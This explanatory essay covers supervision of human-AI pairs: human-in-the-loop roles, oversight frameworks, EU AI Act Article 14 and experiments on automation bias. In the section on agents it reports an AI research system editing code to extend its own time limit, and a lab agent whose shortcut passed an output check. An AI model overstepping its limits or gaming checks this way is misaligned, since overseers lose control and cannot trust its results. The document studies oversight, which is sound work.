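# Supervising augmented agents: what human-in-the-loop practice leaves out and what theory and techniques are missing

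## What is an augmented agent?

An augmented agent is a person and an AI system that work together so closely that nobody can credit what they achieve to either one alone. A doctor who diagnoses patients with the help of software may be part of one, and so may a pilot who shares control of an aircraft with its automated systems. The term and both examples come from Bryant's *Augmented Humanity* (2021). Computer scientists also speak of human-agent systems. A shorter name for the two together is "the pair".

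The concept matters for AI oversight. A common way to keep an AI system safe is to have a person check its work, but it is not obvious what counts as checking when the person and the system did the work together.

### Three kinds of agent

An agent, broadly, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings, pursues goals and acts on them. An AI agent is an AI system that can act in the world on its own. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, gives examples: systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate dangerous industrial processes and propose diagnoses. Such systems need autonomy. A driverless car, for instance, has to avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult a human controller. But the more the car can do without consulting anyone, the less control a human has over it.

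Bryant classifies agents by the processes that direct them. Biological, psychological and social processes direct a human agent's thought and action, and technology plays at most a supporting part. Digital processes direct an artificial agent, with people in a supporting role, and Bryant says the most advanced artificial agents supervise themselves. An augmented agent is a close collaboration between a human and an artificial agent, in which the processes are digital and human "to significant degrees". An agent is therefore not augmented just because it involves both people and technology. For example, a surgeon with a scalpel is a human agent, and an automated warehouse with a technician on call is an artificial agent.

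Calling two things one agent goes against an assumption that Timaite and Castelle find built into decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. They draw on sociology to contest it. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) argues that agency is the right concept for studying how generative AI affects people, for good and ill, but that the theory of agency has to advance first. Supervisors can treat the pair as one agent without settling whether it "really" is one, because in some cases nobody can explain or correct what happened by looking at only one of the two.

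### Supervision and its limits

Bryant defines "supervise" as "to observe and monitor, then direct a process or action". By this definition, a supervisor must both see what happens and have the power to change it, but need not be human or stand outside the process. Bryant lays out nine possible arrangements, in which people and technology each supply a low, medium or high level of supervision. He places surgical practice in the middle, with a medium level of both. In expert medical practice in highly digital settings, both levels are high, and the main risk is that human and technological supervision conflict.

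He illustrates the limits of supervision with two charts. In each, the vertical axis shows how complex the human part of an activity is, and the horizontal axis shows how complex the technological part is. Curved lines mark how much a supervisor can handle. The innermost line is the limit for a person without help, and a line further out is the limit with technological help. As either part becomes more complex, more of the activity falls outside the innermost line, beyond what an unaided person can handle.

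Writing a letter with a pen is high on the human axis, since the thoughts may be difficult, and low on the technological one. Riding in a carriage is low on the human axis and high on the technological one, because the passenger does almost nothing but somebody has to drive and maintain the carriage. Both activities extend only slightly past the innermost line, so a little help is enough to cover the difference.

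If an autonomous vehicle replaces the carriage and a word processor replaces the pen, the passenger still does next to nothing, but much more of the journey is beyond what the passenger could supervise unaided. Bryant places the word processor well past the line too, even though it is fairly easy to use. If supervision falls short, he expects the collaboration to work badly. The vehicle might override its passenger's wishes, or the software might pick up and amplify the writer's prejudices, producing a perfectly written but racially biased news article.

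The charts have no units and no data behind them. Nobody has a common scale for the complexity of a writer's thoughts and the complexity of a car, so the charts cannot show how much of a particular activity is out of reach. Bryant acknowledges that the book is largely conceptual and that its proposals need testing. The outer line is further out only because technology helps the person to supervise. This is a concern because much of that help can come from the same machine that needs supervising. For example, a passenger in an autonomous vehicle may know about an obstacle ahead only because the vehicle's own display shows it.

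Bryant concludes that the "supervision of augmented agency will require new theory and techniques" because people and machines are badly matched. People are comparatively slow, short-sighted and insensitive to small variations, while machines are increasingly fast, far-sighted and oversensitive to them. If the pair is poorly supervised, one may dominate the other or the two may diverge. In 2021 this was mostly a forecast. His everyday examples were the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, which played a fairly small part in their users' thinking.

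### Where a tool ends

Bryant's chart lists the word processor, which most people would consider a tool, as a serious problem of supervision. His glossary also defines "augmented" broadly, as significantly assisted by technologies, especially digital ones. His account depends on the words "close" and "significant", but he gives no threshold for either. Older work on people and computers helps to define them.

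In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would be coupled so tightly that together they would think as no human brain ever had. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that things outside the head, such as a notebook, can literally be part of someone's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking.

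Together, these works suggest that an augmented agent has three distinguishing features: continuous exchange between its members, influence in both directions, and outputs that neither member would have produced alone.

Licklider used the example of a commander directing a battle by computer to explain why people and computers need to exchange information continuously. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer and prints it on a sheet of paper 20 feet long, but the battle is already over. Even if the answer is good, the commander has only consulted the computer. The video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots, is much closer to what Licklider wanted. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds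 to rotate a shape through 90 degrees in the mind, but only about 300 to choose the button and rotate the shape on the screen. Players use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to place it. They do part of the working-out on the screen, several times a minute, and immediately use what they see there to make the next move.

Licklider found that two-way influence between people and machines was missing in his day. In the "mechanically extended man", a term he took from an earlier author, the operator supplied all the initiative and direction, as well as the standard for judging the result, and the machine merely extended an arm or an eye. In some large automated systems, by contrast, he saw that the remaining people mainly did jobs that had proved infeasible to automate, and helped the machine more than it helped them. A pair in the full sense lies between these extremes.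 Generative AI makes this middle ground easy to reach. A student steers the AI with a prompt, and *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes how the reply may then lead the student to reframe a problem, ask a new question or reconsider an assumption.

As for joint outputs, Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. This cannot be sufficient, because it is also true of a pocket calculator. Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, sets out a more demanding idea. It treats a trained person, together with their tools, language and methods, as one interacting system, and borrows the biologists' word "synergism" for a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. One of its examples is an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from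 old drafts. A writer using it would type faster, but would also start to compose differently, writing down thoughts in any order and rearranging them later. Six decades before Bryant made a similar complaint, Engelbart wrote that no existing analytic theory was adequate for evaluating the performance of such a whole, and concluded that the work would have to proceed by experiment.

A person and an AI working together can make mistakes that neither would have made alone, and these mistakes are among the most important cases for supervision.

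Being an augmented agent is a matter of degree. Some philosophers object to the extended mind on grounds that also apply here. If any causal link to an outside object is enough, the mind spreads over far too much of the world, a problem they call cognitive bloat. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* sets out one reply, that the link has to be reliable and persist over time. Clark and Chalmers likewise thought that a guidebook someone consults once is a poor candidate for being part of the mind, and that the description gradually stops applying as cases get stranger. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot one question barely forms a pair with it, but someone who has drafted, argued and revised with it every working day for a year very probably does. Accepting this doesn't require believing that the chatbot is part of anyone's mind.

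### A radiologist and an AI tool

Suppose a radiologist reads head scans for haemorrhages (bleeding inside the skull), and the hospital gives her an AI tool that reads the same scans. Of 100 haemorrhages, the radiologist finds 85 working alone and the AI finds 90 working alone. These figures are invented for illustration and leave out false alarms, which matter a good deal in a real hospital.

How closely the radiologist and the AI form a pair depends on how they work. If she writes her report first and then runs the AI once, as she might run a spelling checker, she is a person with a tool. In a closer pairing, the AI decides which scans she sees first and marks suspicious regions on them. She asks it about a faint shadow, it measures the shadow and drafts a paragraph, and she rewrites the paragraph and looks at the scan again. The reports are then the work of both, and she might struggle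 to say which findings she would have made on her own.

The two separate scores do not determine how well the pair does. Pooling everything either one finds yields 90 haemorrhages if the AI's 10 misses all fall among the radiologist's 15, and all 100 if they never miss the same one. But if a haemorrhage is reported only when both find it, the total is between 75 and 85, which is no better than the radiologist alone and possibly ten worse. Even these limits assume that she still finds whatever she would have found without the AI, which may not hold once its marks affect where she looks.

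### The checker inside the pair

The hospital will probably say that it has a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews, approves or corrects what an AI system does while it operates. Licklider expected something similar in his symbiosis, where people would set the criteria and judge the equipment's contributions. But he also expected that in many operations the contributions of person and machine would blend so completely that they would be hard to separate. His example was a computer that suggests a course of action matching the person's own intuitive judgement. These two expectations are hard to reconcile, because a person can judge the machine's contribution only to the extent that she can tell it apart from her own.

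Clark and Chalmers make the tension sharper, although they were not writing about supervision. Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. They count the notebook as part of his mind partly because he "automatically endorses" what he finds there. They also imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong street for a museum. The twin looks up the address, believes it and walks there. The notebook's error is his own error, because he has no second memory to compare with the notebook.

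The radiologist is better off than Otto's twin because she has her training and can see the scan. She can catch the AI's mistakes even though she is half of the pair, just as people can catch their own. But suppose the AI leaves a small bleed unmarked, and she approves the reading because months of working with the AI have led her to pass quickly over unmarked regions. Her approval gives the hospital little more evidence than the AI's reading alone, since she agreed partly because the AI had left the region unmarked. To find out whether the pair is reliable, the hospital would have to observe how she works with the AI as well as what the AI does, but it has appointed the radiologist herself as the observer.

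## How does human-in-the-loop supervision work today?

Regulators, developers and employers often respond to worries about an AI system by putting a human in the loop, as when a hospital has its radiologist check the AI she works with. The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields, each with a different purpose for including the human.

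### Three jobs for one person

In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm. The autopilot flies the aircraft, and the pilot watches it and takes over if something goes wrong. In work on autonomous weapons, the human authorises action. A machine may pick out a target, but a person decides whether to fire. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback. People label images, correct outputs or choose the better of two answers, and developers use their responses to train the system.

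A human supervisor needs attention and skill to prevent an agent from causing harm, and the authority to approve its actions. Their feedback is useful only if it reflects what they think after checking the agent's work carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three jobs now fall to the ordinary user of an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent asks its user for permission to delete some files. Clicking "approve" is the user's last chance to catch a mistake. The click also authorises the deletion and may become training data. A user who has approved forty requests that day may well click without reading. The click still authorises the deletion, but it no longer guards against mistakes, and it is misleading as training data because it records approval of a plan that nobody examined.

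Careless approval could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training will favour whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not observed it, though each step is plausible.

### Supervisory control and levels of automation

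Much of the thinking about oversight is older than modern AI. From the 1960s onwards, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who operated machines at a distance. In an arrangement he called supervisory control, a computer runs a process from moment to moment through its own sensors and motors, while a person gives it instructions from time to time and receives information back. For example, the operator of an underwater robot might tell it to close a valve. The computer works out how to move each joint of the robot's arm, and the operator watches and takes over if the arm gets stuck.

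Sheridan gives the human supervisor five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still treats two of these, monitoring and intervention, as the fundamental processes of human oversight.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action, which the person can ignore. At the fifth level it carries out the action if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the top, the computer decides and acts, and also decides whether to inform the person. In the strictest sense, a human is in the loop only at the fifth level or below, where the machine needs the person's consent to act. People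 sometimes describe a supervisor who watches and can step in as "on the loop".

The scale is useful for describing a single function, but a human-AI pair can be at several levels at once. For example, an AI that marks suspicious regions on a radiologist's scans is making suggestions. If it also sorts the scans by urgency, it has already acted, and the radiologist may never think about the order.

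A deeper problem with the scale is that levels of automation mostly describe who decides and who acts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) discusses this problem using the military strategist John Boyd's model, which divides action into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The failures that critics of the scale point to, such as operators losing track of the situation, are mostly failures to orient, or make sense of what is going on. This gap is serious when the scale is applied to a human and an AI working as a pair. For example, a radiologist can keep full authority over every diagnosis while the AI's marks shape what she takes the scan to show.

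### Task layer and oversight layer

The framework of Gaube and colleagues is the most complete recent attempt to define human oversight. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and draws on psychology, philosophy and law as well as computing. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation must assign to particular people, whom it trains and fits into its structure. Those people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. Their work is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so signing every report is not effective oversight unless it makes patients safer.

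The framework has two layers: a task layer, which contains the work itself, and an oversight layer, which contains whatever monitors that work. Gaube and colleagues illustrate both with the reading of head scans for haemorrhages. Their task layer consists of the diagnostic task, an AI tool that highlights suspect regions and gives probability scores, the clinicians who use the tool, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer has a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, meaning gradual change in the AI's performance. It also includes software that records diagnoses and flags possible errors, the time the hospital sets aside for review, and the channels front-line and senior staff use to talk to each other.

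Oversight then runs as a loop in which overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk against their goals, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor again to see what changed. Monitoring can fail because the relevant information isn't available, the overseer doesn't notice it, or she misreads it. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. A radiologist might notice that the tool has missed several bleeds in a row and understand what this means, but have no authority to switch it off.

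Gaube and colleagues split the oversight layer into at least three more:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases. A designer might notice drift and retrain the model, or the hospital might change the task, the organisation or the way people work.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer could use patient reports to require retraining.

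Problems also pass from one layer to another. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same odd output can override it each time, but she has to report it to someone else to get it fixed.

### From handover to synergy

The framework has three aims, each more demanding than the last. They are easiest to see in the example of the radiologist who finds 85 of 100 haemorrhages alone and the AI that finds 90.

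The least demanding form of supervision is handover, in which the radiologist takes over if the AI breaks down or meets a case beyond its competence. She then finds 85, provided she knows enough about what was happening to continue the work safely.

The next step is error detection, in which she identifies the AI's mistakes and decides whether to override it. Suppose she catches 6 of its 10 misses but also wrongly rejects 8 haemorrhages that it marked correctly. The pair then finds 88, fewer than the 90 the AI would have found alone.

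The third aim, synergy, requires the overseer to intervene when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would separately. Researchers call this result complementarity. To achieve it, the overseer has to reduce the risks from her own interventions as well as those from the AI.

### Can the framework describe a pair?

The framework allows people in the task layer, so it can describe oversight of an augmented agent. The radiologist and her AI are both in the task layer, and the senior radiologist oversees them from outside. Since systemic oversight can involve changing how people work, the senior radiologist can act on both the radiologist and the AI.

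It is less clear that she would know to do so. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring "the operation and output of the AI system", which directs her attention to the AI's errors more than to how her colleague works with it. Their template for documenting oversight has entries for the abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions of the people in the task layer. These entries describe a person at one moment, and none covers how months of working with the AI have changed that person.

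When the researchers applied the template to a hiring process, they found two designated overseers, each of whom might leave the responsibility to the other. But a completed template can only show that the roles make sense on paper, not whether the people in them will catch errors.

Gaube and colleagues also stress that their framework describes roles, and that one person may fill several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its mistakes and reports strange patterns is both a user and a real-time overseer. If she and the tool form a pair, only the systemic and compliance layers are outside it. The people in those layers often work from aggregate data, over days or weeks. They may well find that the pair misses too many small bleeds, but probably too late to help a patient whose bleed it missed that morning.

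### Overseeing agents that choose their own methods

AI agents make each of these tasks harder because they choose how to do a job as well as doing it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a gap between goal, plan and execution. A user states a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and connected software carries out the plan, changing it along the way. Things can go wrong at each step, even if the final output looks fine.

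They identify four components of effective oversight. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing and interpreting its intermediate steps as well as its results. Control is the power to direct it, for instance by restricting its access to data. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or undoing its actions in time. Intervention depends on the other three, since a user who cannot tell what an agent has done does not know when to pause it. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders gave most attention to intervention and sometimes control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has been doing.

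Users exercise these components through three practices, before, during and after the agent's work. These practices correspond fairly well to Sheridan's five functions.

Supervision begins with steering, which resembles planning and teaching. The user gives instructions, sets limits and supplies context. This works to the extent that the user can foresee what might go wrong and the agent respects the limits. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and found that, when experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

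In real-time monitoring, the user watches the agent work and can intervene. This gives the user the best chance to stop a small error from growing, but it is also the hardest practice to sustain, because the plan and the relevant information keep changing while the user is still trying to understand them.

Auditing agents' work afterwards, which Passi and Singh call post-hoc auditing, removes the time pressure but leaves a lot to read. In one test they cite, five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words.

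Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows what an audit of outputs alone can miss. Researchers there were testing how well agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so it appeared to have passed.

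When the team reviewed the agent's procedure, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the true average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have produced a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

The team caught the shortcut under favourable conditions. They had set the task, they knew the expected answer and the proper method, and their purpose was to examine the agent's work. A biologist using the same agent to analyse new data would have no expected answer for comparison and would probably be eager to start the next experiment. The case is good evidence that overseers need to look at procedure, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

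### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly a demand on the companies that provide these systems. They have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

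- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

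When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this additional rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases if they consider it disproportionate. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

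As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed it, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. There are now two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
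| AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The radiologist's tool would probably fall into the second group. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Even then, many pairs will fall outside the rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Where the rule does apply, its effect is uncertain. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes without evidence that oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is. An overseer may still miss the error even if the provider gives her everything on the list above.

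### Five assumptions about the overseer

Human-in-the-loop practice assumes that the overseer has enough time, stays competent, judges independently, is clearly separate from what she oversees, and has stable standards. Researchers have challenged some of these assumptions much more than others.

The assumption these papers question most widely is that supervisors have enough time. Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires timely intervention, and doubt that users can keep up with an agent as it works. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and think real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact. Manheim and Homewood add that some processes, such as fuel injection in a car, are too fast for any human to supervise. Article 14 does not mention time, though the "support" that Article 26 requires might include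 it.

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on whether overseers stay competent, and sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to a machine get less practice at it and so become worse at judging whether the machine has done it well. Gaube and colleagues consider the skills that overseers need and the difficulty of staying vigilant, but put less weight on the loss of skills that people already had. The Act requires competence and training but does not address what happens to them after overseers have relied on AI for a few years.

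Lawmakers doubted that overseers would judge independently, which is why Article 14 mentions automation bias. Their remedy is to keep overseers aware of the bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Mitchell and colleagues go further and suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Passi and Singh are concerned that agents which are nearly always right encourage complacency. Gaube and colleagues don't quite see independence as the goal, since synergy requires the overseer to rely on the AI whenever that reliance is warranted.

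The distinction between overseer and overseen looks less clear on closer examination. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both, and Mitchell and colleagues focus on that dual role. Manheim and Homewood treat the distinction as partly a management decision. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe this as a machine overseen by a separate person, or as one system with a human component. The factory works the same way under both descriptions, but under the second, somebody must also supervise the inspector's performance. The Act uses the first kind of description. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its approach depends on clearly separated human roles, and that agents make this separation harder to maintain.

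The assumption that overseers' own standards stay stable gets the least scrutiny. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, overseers compare what they see with performance thresholds, legal standards and professional norms, and they watch for drift in the model. Article 14 does not address drift in the overseer's standards. Passi and Singh come closer to the problem, observing that scientists who let an agent choose its methods hand over part of their judgement about what counts as evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on conversations with the chatbot Claude in which users' beliefs or values shifted for the worse, yet the users rated the conversations favourably.

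They also propose tracking how often a person disagrees with the AI, since a falling rate may mean that the person is becoming more acquiescent. But the rate also falls if the AI improves. And if the radiologist gradually comes to agree with the AI that a certain kind of faint shadow is harmless, she will override the AI less often and sincerely believe that it has become more accurate.

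## Does the human still catch the AI's errors?

In an experiment, researchers decide when the AI is wrong, so they can count how often people notice, which they can't do from a hospital's override records.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They looked for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result.

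Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. On about half the puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident rationale.

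The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom worked without the chatbot. The others consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15).

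Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although half of its advice was bad. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. This is a problem for supervision because an overseer who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it or ask a colleague.

The second experiment added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%.

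In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more than half. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. The same participants received both the payments and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

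| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to. These are correlations, and their strength varied between experiments.

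Shaw and Nave measured accuracy directly but partly inferred "surrender". They counted a trial as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot, received a wrong answer and submitted it. People did this on 73.2% of the trials in which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. But some may have thought carefully about the rationale and found it convincing. Others would have given the same answer unaided, since more than half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the share of bad advice that people followed.

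### Can people learn that an adviser is unreliable?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become wary of an assistant that keeps making mistakes. Participants discussed five questions in turn with an AI. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

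When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference, so four wrong answers in a row did not make people measurably less likely to be persuaded. In a further experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

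The questions were so hard that, in a preliminary test, people chose the right one of two answers only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against. A radiologist has much more, but she may not get the feedback that made the difference here, because a bleed that she and the AI both miss may be found days later, at another hospital, or not at all.

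Neither set of experiments shows how often people miss an AI's errors in ordinary work. Current AI systems do not get half of such puzzles wrong, and Shaw and Nave chose errors that people were already inclined to make. Participants worked for one session, outside any profession, with little at stake. It isn't clear whether they missed more errors than people would in ordinary work, or fewer. Rarer errors might stand out more, or people might miss more of them because they have stopped checking after a long run of good answers.

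### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a person will usually do better by deferring to a system that is more accurate than they are. Their data partly support this. Averaging the two AI columns for the first experiment gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working without AI, so people did slightly better with an assistant that was wrong half the time. But people given incentives and feedback, who were already trying hard, did no better overall with the assistant, averaging 63% with it and 64% without it.

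*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to analyse separately how well a person can tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting advice readily helps, especially if the person is good at telling good advice from bad. When the person is more accurate, it is better to accept advice less readily.

A simple calculation shows what this means for supervision. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers the person follows, and *f* the share of wrong answers the person follows. Suppose that rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the right one, and rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong one. The person's accuracy is then

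*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

At the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, *h* = 0.927 and *f* = 0.798, a person using an AI that is right 95% of the time would be about 89% accurate, nearly double what participants achieved alone. Over 100 questions, though, this person would correct one of the AI's five errors and change seven of its right answers to wrong ones. Anyone who just wants good answers would be wise to defer more. But an organisation that appointed this person to catch the five errors would get very little benefit.

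So deferring to an AI can be sensible and still be a failure of oversight. It is sensible only if the person has good reason to think the AI is better than they are at the kind of case in front of them. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people often can't tell this from the advice itself.

### Do pairs beat their better member?

Even so, some human-AI pairs may achieve complementarity, meaning they do better than either member alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

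Human-AI pairs did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs outperformed both members when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

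Some results were more encouraging. Human-AI pairs showed losses on decision tasks but gains on creative tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. One might have hoped that generative AI would turn the loss into a gain, because people can question it and argue with it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and they plan to keep updating the results. The October 2026 version draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

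Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI working alone, so most experiments could not have detected this shortfall. A study that compares only people with and without AI will report a success even if the AI would have done better by itself. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Choosing the better of the human and the AI after seeing their scores also biases the comparison slightly against the combination, because chance will sometimes have inflated the higher score.

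Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a question for further study, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding raises doubts about human-in-the-loop practice, which typically gives the person and the AI the same question and asks one to check the other.

### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

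Medicine is a harder test of the idea that people cannot catch an AI's errors, because doctors can compare its advice with their own knowledge. Several medical trials have also measured the AI alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

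Later trials found larger benefits from AI, but clinicians working with it still did not outperform the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the clinician's or the AI's opinion came first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians working with it.

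*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. Ninety-seven participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Those without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

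In the kidney trial, the pairs fell short mainly because doctors ignored good advice, rather than because they surrendered to the AI. Participants in the AI group gave their own diagnosis before they saw GPT-5's. In 178 cases they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected themselves in only 85. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion, but this figure may overstate how well doctors resist bad advice, because the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right.

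*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 101 American physicians and cases from real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the model and scored below leading models working alone. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians and the AI, so each knew things the other did not.

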